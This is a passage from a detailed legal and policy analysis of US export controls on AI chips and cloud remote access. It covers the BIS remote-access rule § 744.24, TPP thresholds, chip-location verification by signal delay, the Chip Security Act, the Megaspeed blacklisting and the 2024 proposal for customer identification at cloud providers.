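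This was close to what a cloud rule needs, since BIS would know the site, the equipment and at least some of the customers, and would keep receiving reports from the operator. But the operator still did the daily checking, and BIS learned about customers from those reports only after the fact.

The threat of losing approval also works better on recipients that need regular supplies. In 2025, BIS removed the Chinese factories of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older part of the programme. Losing approval affects a chip factory quickly because it needs a steady supply of parts and equipment, but a data centre with all its chips installed can run for years before it needs the next generation.

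Holland & Knight note that the remote-access rule abolished the Data Center VEU authorisation in November 2026. Older copies of the EAR may not reflect this change, as CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still appeared in a version checked in August 2026. The new rule still uses approved recipients, but on a smaller scale. For example, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

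### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

A January 2026 BIS rule uses the licence application to impose duties on a data centre's later dealings with its customers. The rule covers the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and less powerful chips bound for China or Macau, provided they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS reviews an application case by case only if the exporter makes a series of certifications.

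Some of the certifications concern supply. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, measured by aggregate TPP, and may not delay American orders. Several others look very much like terms for a cloud contract:

- The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS.
- It must list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
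- It must confirm that nobody will give remote access to military or military-intelligence end users or to parties on the Entity List.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it will not transfer model weights trained on them to an end user missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

A Chinese company may therefore use the chips remotely if the application names it and no other restriction applies. The term on weights covers trained models that a customer could take away, but it relies on a promise made before shipment, and somebody still has to check whether the recipient keeps it.

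BIS requires much stronger proof about the hardware than about the recipient's customer checks. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter has described, although it may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the deal. The rule does not require a comparable outsider to test the recipient's customer checks after delivery. Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate.

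The recipient is best placed to know who uses the chips, but it earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away. The exporter depends largely on what the recipient tells it. Morgan Lewis warns that signed statements cannot by themselves outweigh signs of a violation, and that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. BIS officers would need access to a site in China and to its customer records. An independent auditor could partly make up for these limits by picking accounts at random, tracing their owners and comparing the listed users with the usage logs. The licence would have to require these checks and give the auditor a right of entry.

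Few sales have tested these terms. The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that a very small number of H200s had gone to China, according to UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling them there. An approval for 880,000 chips is therefore no evidence that recipients carried out the promised checks, or that BIS could have caught them if they hadn't.

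### Locating a chip by signal delay

A government or chip maker could check a chip's approximate location remotely, without sending an officer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark servers" at known locations. In a typical design, the server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance.

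The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200 × t kilometres, so the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. An operator using radio links could get a reply back faster than ordinary fibre allows, because radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second. The cautious limit for a 10-millisecond reply is therefore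 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

The same reading from a server in Hanoi would not show that the chip was still in Vietnam, because Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometres away and the Chinese border is much closer. The server would need a reply within roughly a millisecond to rule out China. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds time, so a chip that has never moved may fail such a strict test. Several landmark servers in different places narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

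The test depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If somebody extracts it, a computer in Malaysia can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to relay the question to Shenzhen and the answer back, which takes too long. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't answer, so a rule must set how often chips have to reply and what happens when one misses a test.

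Passing a location test shows that a chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, but not who was using it. A company in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia, and the chip will pass every test throughout the rental, so location tests can't replace a cloud provider's checks on its customers. The tests are suited to detecting the kind of smuggling that the policy researcher Erich Grunewald describes in Transformer, in which a shell company imports chips legally into a third country, then relabels them and ships them to China.

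### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November, the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the act to the final defence package. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before. She cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, and the final text had not yet been published. The act was not yet law on that date, because Congress still had to pass the package and the president still had to sign it.

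The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent advanced chips sent abroad from being diverted to countries such as China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the act would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips, so signal delay would not be the only option. A sworn statement is much easier to fake than a timed reply, so the act's effect would depend heavily on which methods the department accepted.

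In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. CSET concluded in September that the signal method was also the cheapest option.

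On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool for Commerce Department audits. The tool checks the identity and location of a company's chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery. These claims come from Nvidia, which has only just made the programme compulsory.

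Infobae notes that the act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the largest known test of these checks. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

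The most serious claims about Megaspeed remain allegations. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had allegedly made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory all its chips.

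The Commerce and Justice Departments say US authorities opened an investigation in 2024, and that Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports from their joint statement that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It determined that they were acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, and cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products. The listing is an administrative decision, and no court has yet decided whether anyone committed a crime. Investigations in the United States and Singapore were still under way.

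The *New York Times* allegation covers two acts, and the checks described above would be more useful for detecting one than the other. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, a count of serial numbers or a signal-delay test could reveal that they were gone. If it rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies, both tests and the inventory that Megaspeed has promised would show every chip in place. It is also less clear that such rentals broke the law, because the rules on remote access through third countries were unsettled before November 2026, as WilmerHale points out.

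Financial records may be more useful for the second question, who used the chips. One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which an officer counting servers would not have found. The arrangement does not prove that Alibaba used the chips, but it is a good reason to ask who did.

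The authorities were also slow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the request for records, but BIS took another 17 months to list the company. Nvidia's decision did not bind other sellers in the meantime. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Investigators can have good reasons to wait, since a listing warns the suspect, but BIS listed Megaspeed only after lawmakers and the Treasury secretary had complained in public. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

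The reach of Megaspeed's listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS rejects his reading and says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. On either view, the listing restricts what Megaspeed can obtain from now on, but does not recover hardware already delivered or, by itself, disconnect anyone using it.

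## Applying export law to remote access

A government can regulate the customers already using Megaspeed's chips only if it has a law that covers the use of a chip over a network as well as its sale. For most of the past two decades, BIS held that export law did not cover such use.

### The cloud advice and offshore renting

BIS first advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It applied the same reasoning to software, so a foreign customer could run a dual-use program on a US server without an export taking place if the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

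The advice became much more useful to Chinese companies after October 2022, when they could no longer freely buy the most advanced chips. A year later, BIS extended the chip controls to exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the text did not expressly address whether a data centre that rented chips to a Chinese company held them "for" that company, so renting appeared lawful. Before long, commentators regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips. Import figures cannot show how many of these chips were rented out, because smugglers probably moved some of them on to China.

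Some of the rentals were large. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The chips were in 32 racks belonging to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. At 2,592,000 TPP each, the racks totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold that BIS later set.

By then BIS had begun to qualify its advice. In May 2025 it warned that a chip seller might need a licence if it knew that an IaaS provider would use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese party, where the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese customer. BIS also told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely. A 10-megawatt site can power about 7,000 H100s, if each accounts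 for about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling.

About a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to China-headquartered companies outside China. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could therefore no longer count on receiving the chips itself, but the guidance did not clearly stop it from renting them from someone else.

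### Three legal routes

The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by adding remote access to the activities controlled under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorises the EAR. That statute already covers exports, reexports (onward shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers. Under the amended statute, BIS could require a licence for remote access itself. Such a rule could also apply to data centres in the United States, since no chip would have to leave the country.

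The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. BIS had advocated for it, according to WilmerHale, but it had not become law by 18 November. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The rule regulates remote access through actions the statute already covers. It requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent enough of them to certain customers. If a data centre later switches to such customers, the rule treats the switch as a transfer (in-country), even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same operator.

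A government can also ban the service directly instead of using export law. The European Union's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, prohibits EU companies from providing high-performance computing to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. The US Treasury imposed a narrower ban in June 2024, barring US persons from supplying cloud services for certain business-management and design software to anyone in Russia.

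A service ban avoids any argument about whether a chip has been transferred, and it applies regardless of who made the chip. But it binds only providers under the government's authority, so a Russian company that loses its EU provider can look for one in Dubai. Export law applies to the hardware wherever it is, so a Malaysian operator with no other link to the United States still has to comply with the EAR if it rents out Nvidia chips.

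| Route | What it controls | Who must comply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of a controlled item over a network | Those whom BIS names in later rules | Not yet law |
| Remote-access rule | Supply of chips to certain data centres, and later changes in their use | Anyone who supplies or holds chips subject to the EAR outside the United States | Depends on a wide reading of "transfer" |
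| EU ban on services to Russia | The computing service | EU companies and persons | Providers elsewhere can take the customer |

### What § 744.24 covers

The main data-centre control is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it "a logical extension of existing controls" in the preamble to the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The text uses the term "Super Intelligence", which a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".

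A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they are going to a data centre that is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing to or for covered companies. A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions are unavailable unless BIS says otherwise.

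The control also covers servers that contain the chips, as well as associated software and technology. A foreign-made product is normally exempt from the EAR if its controlled US content is small enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that reexporters cannot use this exemption when they know the chips inside will serve the prohibited end use. In that case, the control covers even a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips.

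BIS did not translate its threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review article did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A provider that rents out the newest hardware by the rack can offer three racks without a licence but needs one for the fourth. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. That rule's limit, however, applied to chips shipped to a buyer, whereas the new one applies to the computing power that covered companies can access.

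The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", which can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting that access among connected buildings. A digital link between the sites is enough for the rule to combine them. If a covered customer has 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Seoul, and the operator runs the sites as a single pool, the customer has access to a combined 12.7 million TPP.

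Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for covered customers from the rest. That could make compliance easier, but it also shows how much the rule's effect depends on network design. An operator might cut the links between two sites and serve the same customer from both, staying below the threshold at each. Large training runs would suffer because their chips need to exchange data constantly, but many small jobs would not.

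According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not settle whether an operator must add together the access it gives to unrelated covered companies at the same site. Two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would be far below the threshold if counted separately, but above it if counted together. The plural phrase "companies headquartered in" supports adding them up, as does the control's focus on what the data centre provides. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count the total.

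### Due diligence on the customer's customers

A chip seller usually has no contract with the people who rent the chips from a data centre. Under Note 3 to § 744.24, the seller must still obtain, and be able to produce, enough information about the data centre's KYC checks on those customers. The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them.

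The ownership enquiry is wider than the basic test for a licence. Suppose a Japanese data centre rents chips to a Singapore start-up, and a Beijing fund owns 30 per cent of the start-up. The data centre's checks should find the fund. The fund's stake does not make the start-up a covered company, because the start-up has its headquarters in Singapore and a minority shareholder is not normally a company's ultimate parent. However, Holland & Knight think the note may extend the term "ultimate parent" to companies that have control without majority ownership. According to the preamble, BIS looks so deeply into ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

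The operator may also have to ask whom its customers serve, because the rule counts computing that another customer uses to train a model for a covered company, to help with that training, or to provide the company with a model. Training a model to order is fairly distinct work, but providing one can mean selling an ordinary subscription. If a developer uses 5,000 H100s in Ireland and a Shanghai bank subscribes to its chatbot, the operator would need to know about the bank and then decide how many of the 5,000 chips serve it, though the bank's own questions might occupy only two or three.

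An operator is unlikely to know any of this under its existing contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect data centres to amend their agreements with customers, and those customers to amend their terms with their own clients. A workable clause would require the customer to disclose its ultimate parent and any model training for a covered company, and to report changes. Such a clause would be harder to write for routine access to a finished model, because the developer may have millions of users.

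The rule's wording largely settles the lawyers' disagreement about a data centre that cannot or will not answer the seller's questions. A missing answer is a red flag that "presumptively provides" the seller with knowledge unless the seller resolves the flag before proceeding. The seller can still rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as an outside audit or public ownership records. Otherwise, it must apply for a licence or refuse the sale.

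The presumption puts an operator in a difficult position because the operator may owe its customers confidentiality, and a large chip supplier may also sell to the operator's competitors. The supplier needs to know whether the checks are reliable and whether any covered company exceeds the threshold, but it seldom needs every tenant's name. BIS could get the same assurance by letting an operator file its customer information with the government and give the supplier a certificate.

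### Changes of use after delivery

When a seller ships chips, it can know only what the data centre is doing or plans to do at that time. After that, the duty falls mainly on the operator. If the centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale finds no exemption for foreign data centres run by American companies.

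When a supplier ships covered items without a licence, the rule requires it to include a written warning that a later change to the restricted use needs BIS authorisation and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of these warnings. A warning cannot prove that the operator complied, but it is meant to prevent claims of ignorance and makes them much harder to believe in a later investigation.

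BIS can also impose the licence requirement directly through an "is informed" notice, in which it tells a named company, or a wider group through an amendment to the EAR, that particular transactions need a licence because of the risk. This is useful for rentals because BIS may learn from intelligence that a data centre's new tenant is a front for a Chinese company, and can then warn the suppliers without waiting for them to find out themselves.

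The 90-day period for data centres already providing "significant" computing to covered companies ends on 17 February 2027. An operator must have received its licence by then, not just applied for it. At the average processing time of 62 days, it would have to apply by 17 December 2026, four weeks after the rule took effect.

Most lawyers find this provision unclear. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. It also does not specify which prohibition an existing service would breach after day 90. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which would worry a company that buys new chips every year but might be an acceptable risk for one that already has all the chips it needs. A clearer rule would state the duty to stop service, set a date and specify what happens to customers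 whose applications are still pending.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 2,000 H100s at a data centre in Japan that is not linked to any other site. The chips have 15,832 TPP each, or about 31.7 million in total, and the operator bought them lawfully before the rule. In January 2027, a company headquartered in Shenzhen rents 600 of them. In July, the seventh month of its contract, the company asks for 800. No other covered company uses the site.

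The first of two tests is the 12 million threshold in § 744.24. The second comes from the older § 744.23, which BIS now reads as covering chips exported for a data centre where a covered company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of total compute.

| Chips rented | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site | New threshold | More than 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (month one) | 9,499,200 | 30% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
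| 757 | 11,984,824 | 37.9% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 758 | 12,000,656 | 37.9% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 800 (month seven) | 12,665,600 | 40% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 1,001 | 15,847,832 | 50.1% | Crossed | Crossed |

The operator needs a licence before it provides the 758th chip, even though no machine moves and the customer's name stays the same. The average wait for a licence is 62 days, so the operator would have to apply by the end of April, and the contract should require the customer to give at least 62 days' notice of an increase. While it waits, the operator can supply up to 757 chips. If BIS refuses the licence, the customer cannot have 800, but § 744.24 does not require the operator to take away the original 600.

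The size of the site determines which limit a customer reaches first. Half of a 1,000-chip site is 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, so a Chinese tenant with 550 chips would pass the new test and fail the older one. The two limits are equal at a site of about 1,515 H100s. At larger sites, a covered customer reaches 12 million TPP first. An operator therefore has to check both limits, and recalculate the half-site limit whenever it adds or retires hardware.

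The example assumes that "total compute" means installed capacity. BIS's wording suggests this, since it refers to the remote user "of the data center computing capacity". If "total compute" meant computing actually used, the result could be different. If the other customers ran only 700 chips in July, the Shenzhen company's 800 would be 53 per cent of use. A rule with a percentage test should state what the percentage is of and over what period the operator should measure it.

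The increase would also affect the operator's later purchases. As § 744.24 is worded, a supplier needs a licence for chips destined for a data centre that "is providing" more than the threshold to covered companies, whether or not those companies will use the new chips. If the operator orders another 200 H100s in September for a Japanese university, the supplier must consider the Shenzhen company's 800 H100s. This gives an expanding operator a strong reason to keep covered customers below the threshold, and could delay supplies to customers with no connection to China.

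A customer could avoid the result by renting 600 H100s from this operator and 600 from an unrelated competitor. The customer would have 19 million TPP in total, but neither data centre would provide more than 9.5 million. The linked-site test does not cover this arrangement, because the sites do not operate together, and neither operator knows about the other contract.

### Recommender systems and the five countries

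The exception for commercial recommender systems would allow a large Chinese retailer to rent thousands of chips for product recommendations, which BIS says do not pose the same national security threat. Anyone using the exception must report to BIS the covered company's name, the aggregate TPP and the due diligence performed. This information would not reveal a change of software. In the Shenzhen example, the operator could ask for a fixed software image (a copy of the programs the machines are allowed to run) and inspect it periodically. This is easier when the operator manages the machines than when the customer controls its own operating system.

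The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries with a higher risk of diversion comes from § 742.6 of the EAR and applies even if no covered company will use the chips. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review article on the rule, the supplier must identify:

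- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

These reports cover the movement of hardware, so they would help BIS calculate how much computing a US company has in Malaysia, but they do not record who rents it. The exemption removes only the licence requirement based on destination. An American cloud company can receive 5,000 H100s in Johor without a licence under § 742.6, but it still needs one under § 744.24 if it rents 800 of them to the company in Shenzhen.

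### Where the rule fits poorly

If the Shenzhen company rented its 800 H100s in Virginia instead of Japan, § 744.24 would not apply. The rule controls exports, reexports and transfers (in-country), and the EAR define a transfer (in-country) as taking place within a foreign country. Chips that an American data centre buys from an American supplier have not been exported. Other restrictions on a particular customer may still apply.

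BIS justifies the rule by what covered companies could do with the computing, such as developing weapons or preparing cyberattacks, and a model trained in Virginia is as useful for those purposes as one trained in Osaka. Misuse in Virginia is easier for US investigators to find, because they can serve a subpoena on a company there and visit its premises without asking another government, and this is an argument for treating domestic data centres differently. But the rule omits them because of the limits of the legal route that BIS chose. The Remote Access Security Act would be a better basis for a rule that covered both domestic and foreign data centres.

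The operator of a data centre abroad knows its tenants best, but the rule makes it responsible only after the sale. At the point of sale, the supplier needs a licence and must collect the information. This gives BIS leverage, because suppliers such as Nvidia depend on US permission and a refusal to sell can hurt an operator, but BIS doesn't regularly see who the operator's customers are. After the sale, the operator must notice when a covered customer reaches the threshold and report itself by applying for a licence.

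The threshold is also poorly suited to a rule aimed at dangerous uses. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule does not ban US chips in allied data centres. A Chinese company that stays below 758 H100s can use them for anything the other controls permit. BIS wanted to limit computing on the scale needed to train or run advanced models. A chip count is a reasonable first filter for that, though it does not limit cumulative use.

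The rule covers many more operators than the Data Center Validated End-User programme it abolished, but most of them will have no contact with BIS until they need a licence.

### BIS's authority and its reading of older rules

BIS's case for the rule begins with an inconsistency between buying and renting chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy 800 H100s for its own data centre in Japan, but it could apparently rent 800 in a neighbouring data centre without one and train the same models. BIS argues that the computing could help covered companies develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. On that view, controlling only possession of the chips does not address much of what the government wanted to prevent.

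Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that BIS had the power to act. WilmerHale notes that the rule appears to regulate a service that non-US companies provide, although the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over items and BIS had long said that this service was not an export. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggested that the agency needed a new statute. But an agency can ask for clear authority without conceding that it has none, so this support weakens BIS's position without disproving it.

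The doubt is greater for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has long required licences for sales when the seller knows that the buyer intends a prohibited use. Requiring one for chips on their way to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers is similar, because there is a shipment to license and a seller who knows its purpose. BIS's case is weaker when an operator already has the chips and takes on a new tenant. BIS can point out that the EAR definition of a transfer includes a change of end use and does not require anything to move. An operator could reply that it is still using the chips to rent out computing, and that under the 2009 advice the tenant receives no item.

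A court might not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the rules that companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies, although companies can still argue that BIS has exceeded its statutory powers. An operator that depends on regular supplies of US chips may also choose to apply for a licence rather than sue the agency that grants it.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the accompanying press release, says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. This does not affect whether the rule is lawful, but BIS must now interpret a text that it publicly attributes to others.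 It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule binds companies in the meantime.

The sharpest dispute concerns chips that sellers exported before November 2026. In the preamble, BIS says that § 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments where the covered company is the recipient. BIS reads the words "for an entity", in force since 2023, as already applying to a shipment to a data centre if a covered company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user. It advises companies that violated the section under this reading to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

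Morrison Foerster call these claims about earlier projects significant but contestable, and the National Law Review article on the "new toaster" treats them as a retroactive prohibition. BIS can answer the obvious objection that the claims contradict its own cloud advice. The advice concerned what a provider supplies to its customer, while § 744.23 concerns why a seller shipped chips to the provider. It is therefore possible that the rental is not an export but the earlier shipment needed a licence.

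The history is harder to reconcile with the claim that this was always the rule. In 2023, BIS asked the public how it should handle cloud access to controlled chips. Its May 2025 guidance warned about training for weapons and military intelligence, so a seller could reasonably conclude that other rentals were allowed. Since the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting, a seller would also have had little reason to check whether one tenant used more than half of a data centre.

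If BIS is right about the older section, the consequences extend beyond the original seller. Suppose a server maker shipped 1,000 H100s to Malaysia in 2024 without a licence, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 700 of them. The shipment would have needed one, so General Prohibition 10 would now bar anyone who knows of the violation from servicing, financing or selling those servers. The data centre operator would need legal advice before replacing a failed power supply, even if it had ended the Chinese company's contract the day the new rule came out.

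## Identifying customers and checking them again

A data-centre operator needs to know who its customers are and who owns them to comply with the remote-access rule and answer its chip suppliers' questions. The rule does not set out a procedure for identifying customers. The most detailed American draft of such a procedure is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that January to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers anonymously. It would have required every US IaaS provider to run a Customer Identification Program, a written procedure for collecting, verifying and storing customers' details.

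### Status and legal basis of the 2024 proposal

The proposal is not binding. BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal since. Readers can check for a revival in the regulatory agenda of the Department of Commerce (2026), which lists rules under consideration.

The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. BIS relied on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers. The second, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added duties concerning foreign resellers and reports on large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still have a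 legal basis and the training reports do not.

The legal basis for the reseller duties is less clear. The 2021 order covers any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of a US provider's products, and BIS could argue that a reseller's customer is a sub-lessee. A provider could answer that the government needed a second order to impose duties concerning foreign resellers.

The proposal would have covered data centres in Virginia, which the remote-access rule does not cover. But it left out foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so a Japanese subsidiary of an American cloud company would have had no duties under it.

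### What a customer provides at sign-up

The draft applies to almost every kind of rented computing, from free trials to whole machines, and has no minimum size. Egan and Heim's scheme of 2023 covers only the largest AI customers and asks them for much more:

| Subject | 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Trading names, main place of business, country of incorporation | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, articles of association, tax or similar number |
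| People | Beneficial owners | Directors, senior managers, board members and beneficial owners; for key personnel and owners, also nationality, date and place of birth, home address and government identity number |
| Payment | Card, bank account, cryptocurrency wallet or other source | Source of funds, if unclear |
| Use | Locations of use; network address and time of each access | Purpose in outline, and details of anyone who will sublet the computing |

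The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. It also did not ask for the customer's corporate parent, which matters more for applying the chip controls than for catching a hacker.

Before opening an account, a provider would have to verify a foreign customer's identity using documents, such as a certificate of incorporation, other methods, such as looking the company up in an official register, or both. The checks would have to give the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Providers could choose methods that suit their business, but BIS would find it hard to penalise one that chose a weak method in good faith. A rule for large AI customers could avoid this by requiring at least one source that the customer does not control.

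The draft is inconsistent about customers awaiting verification. It requires verification before an account opens, but also requires providers to set terms for using an account while verification continues. For AI chips, the safest way to allow such use is to cap it. Eight H100s running for 14 days would supply 2,688 chip-hours, or about 3.9 × 10^21 operations at the 40 per cent rate used earlier. That is enough to test software, but less than half a per cent of a job of 10^24 operations.

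Providers would keep identity records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, while exporters keep theirs for five years. A data-centre operator that may have to explain a rental to BIS would be wise to keep its records for five years too.

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told BIS that it had "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and on users who value their privacy. The objection is strong against a rule with no minimum size, because a person abroad renting a small web server would have to hand over an address, payment details and a record of every login. It is much weaker against checks on companies that rent hundreds of AI chips.

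### Tracing the owners

Under the draft, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. BIS asked for comments on what substantial control should mean.

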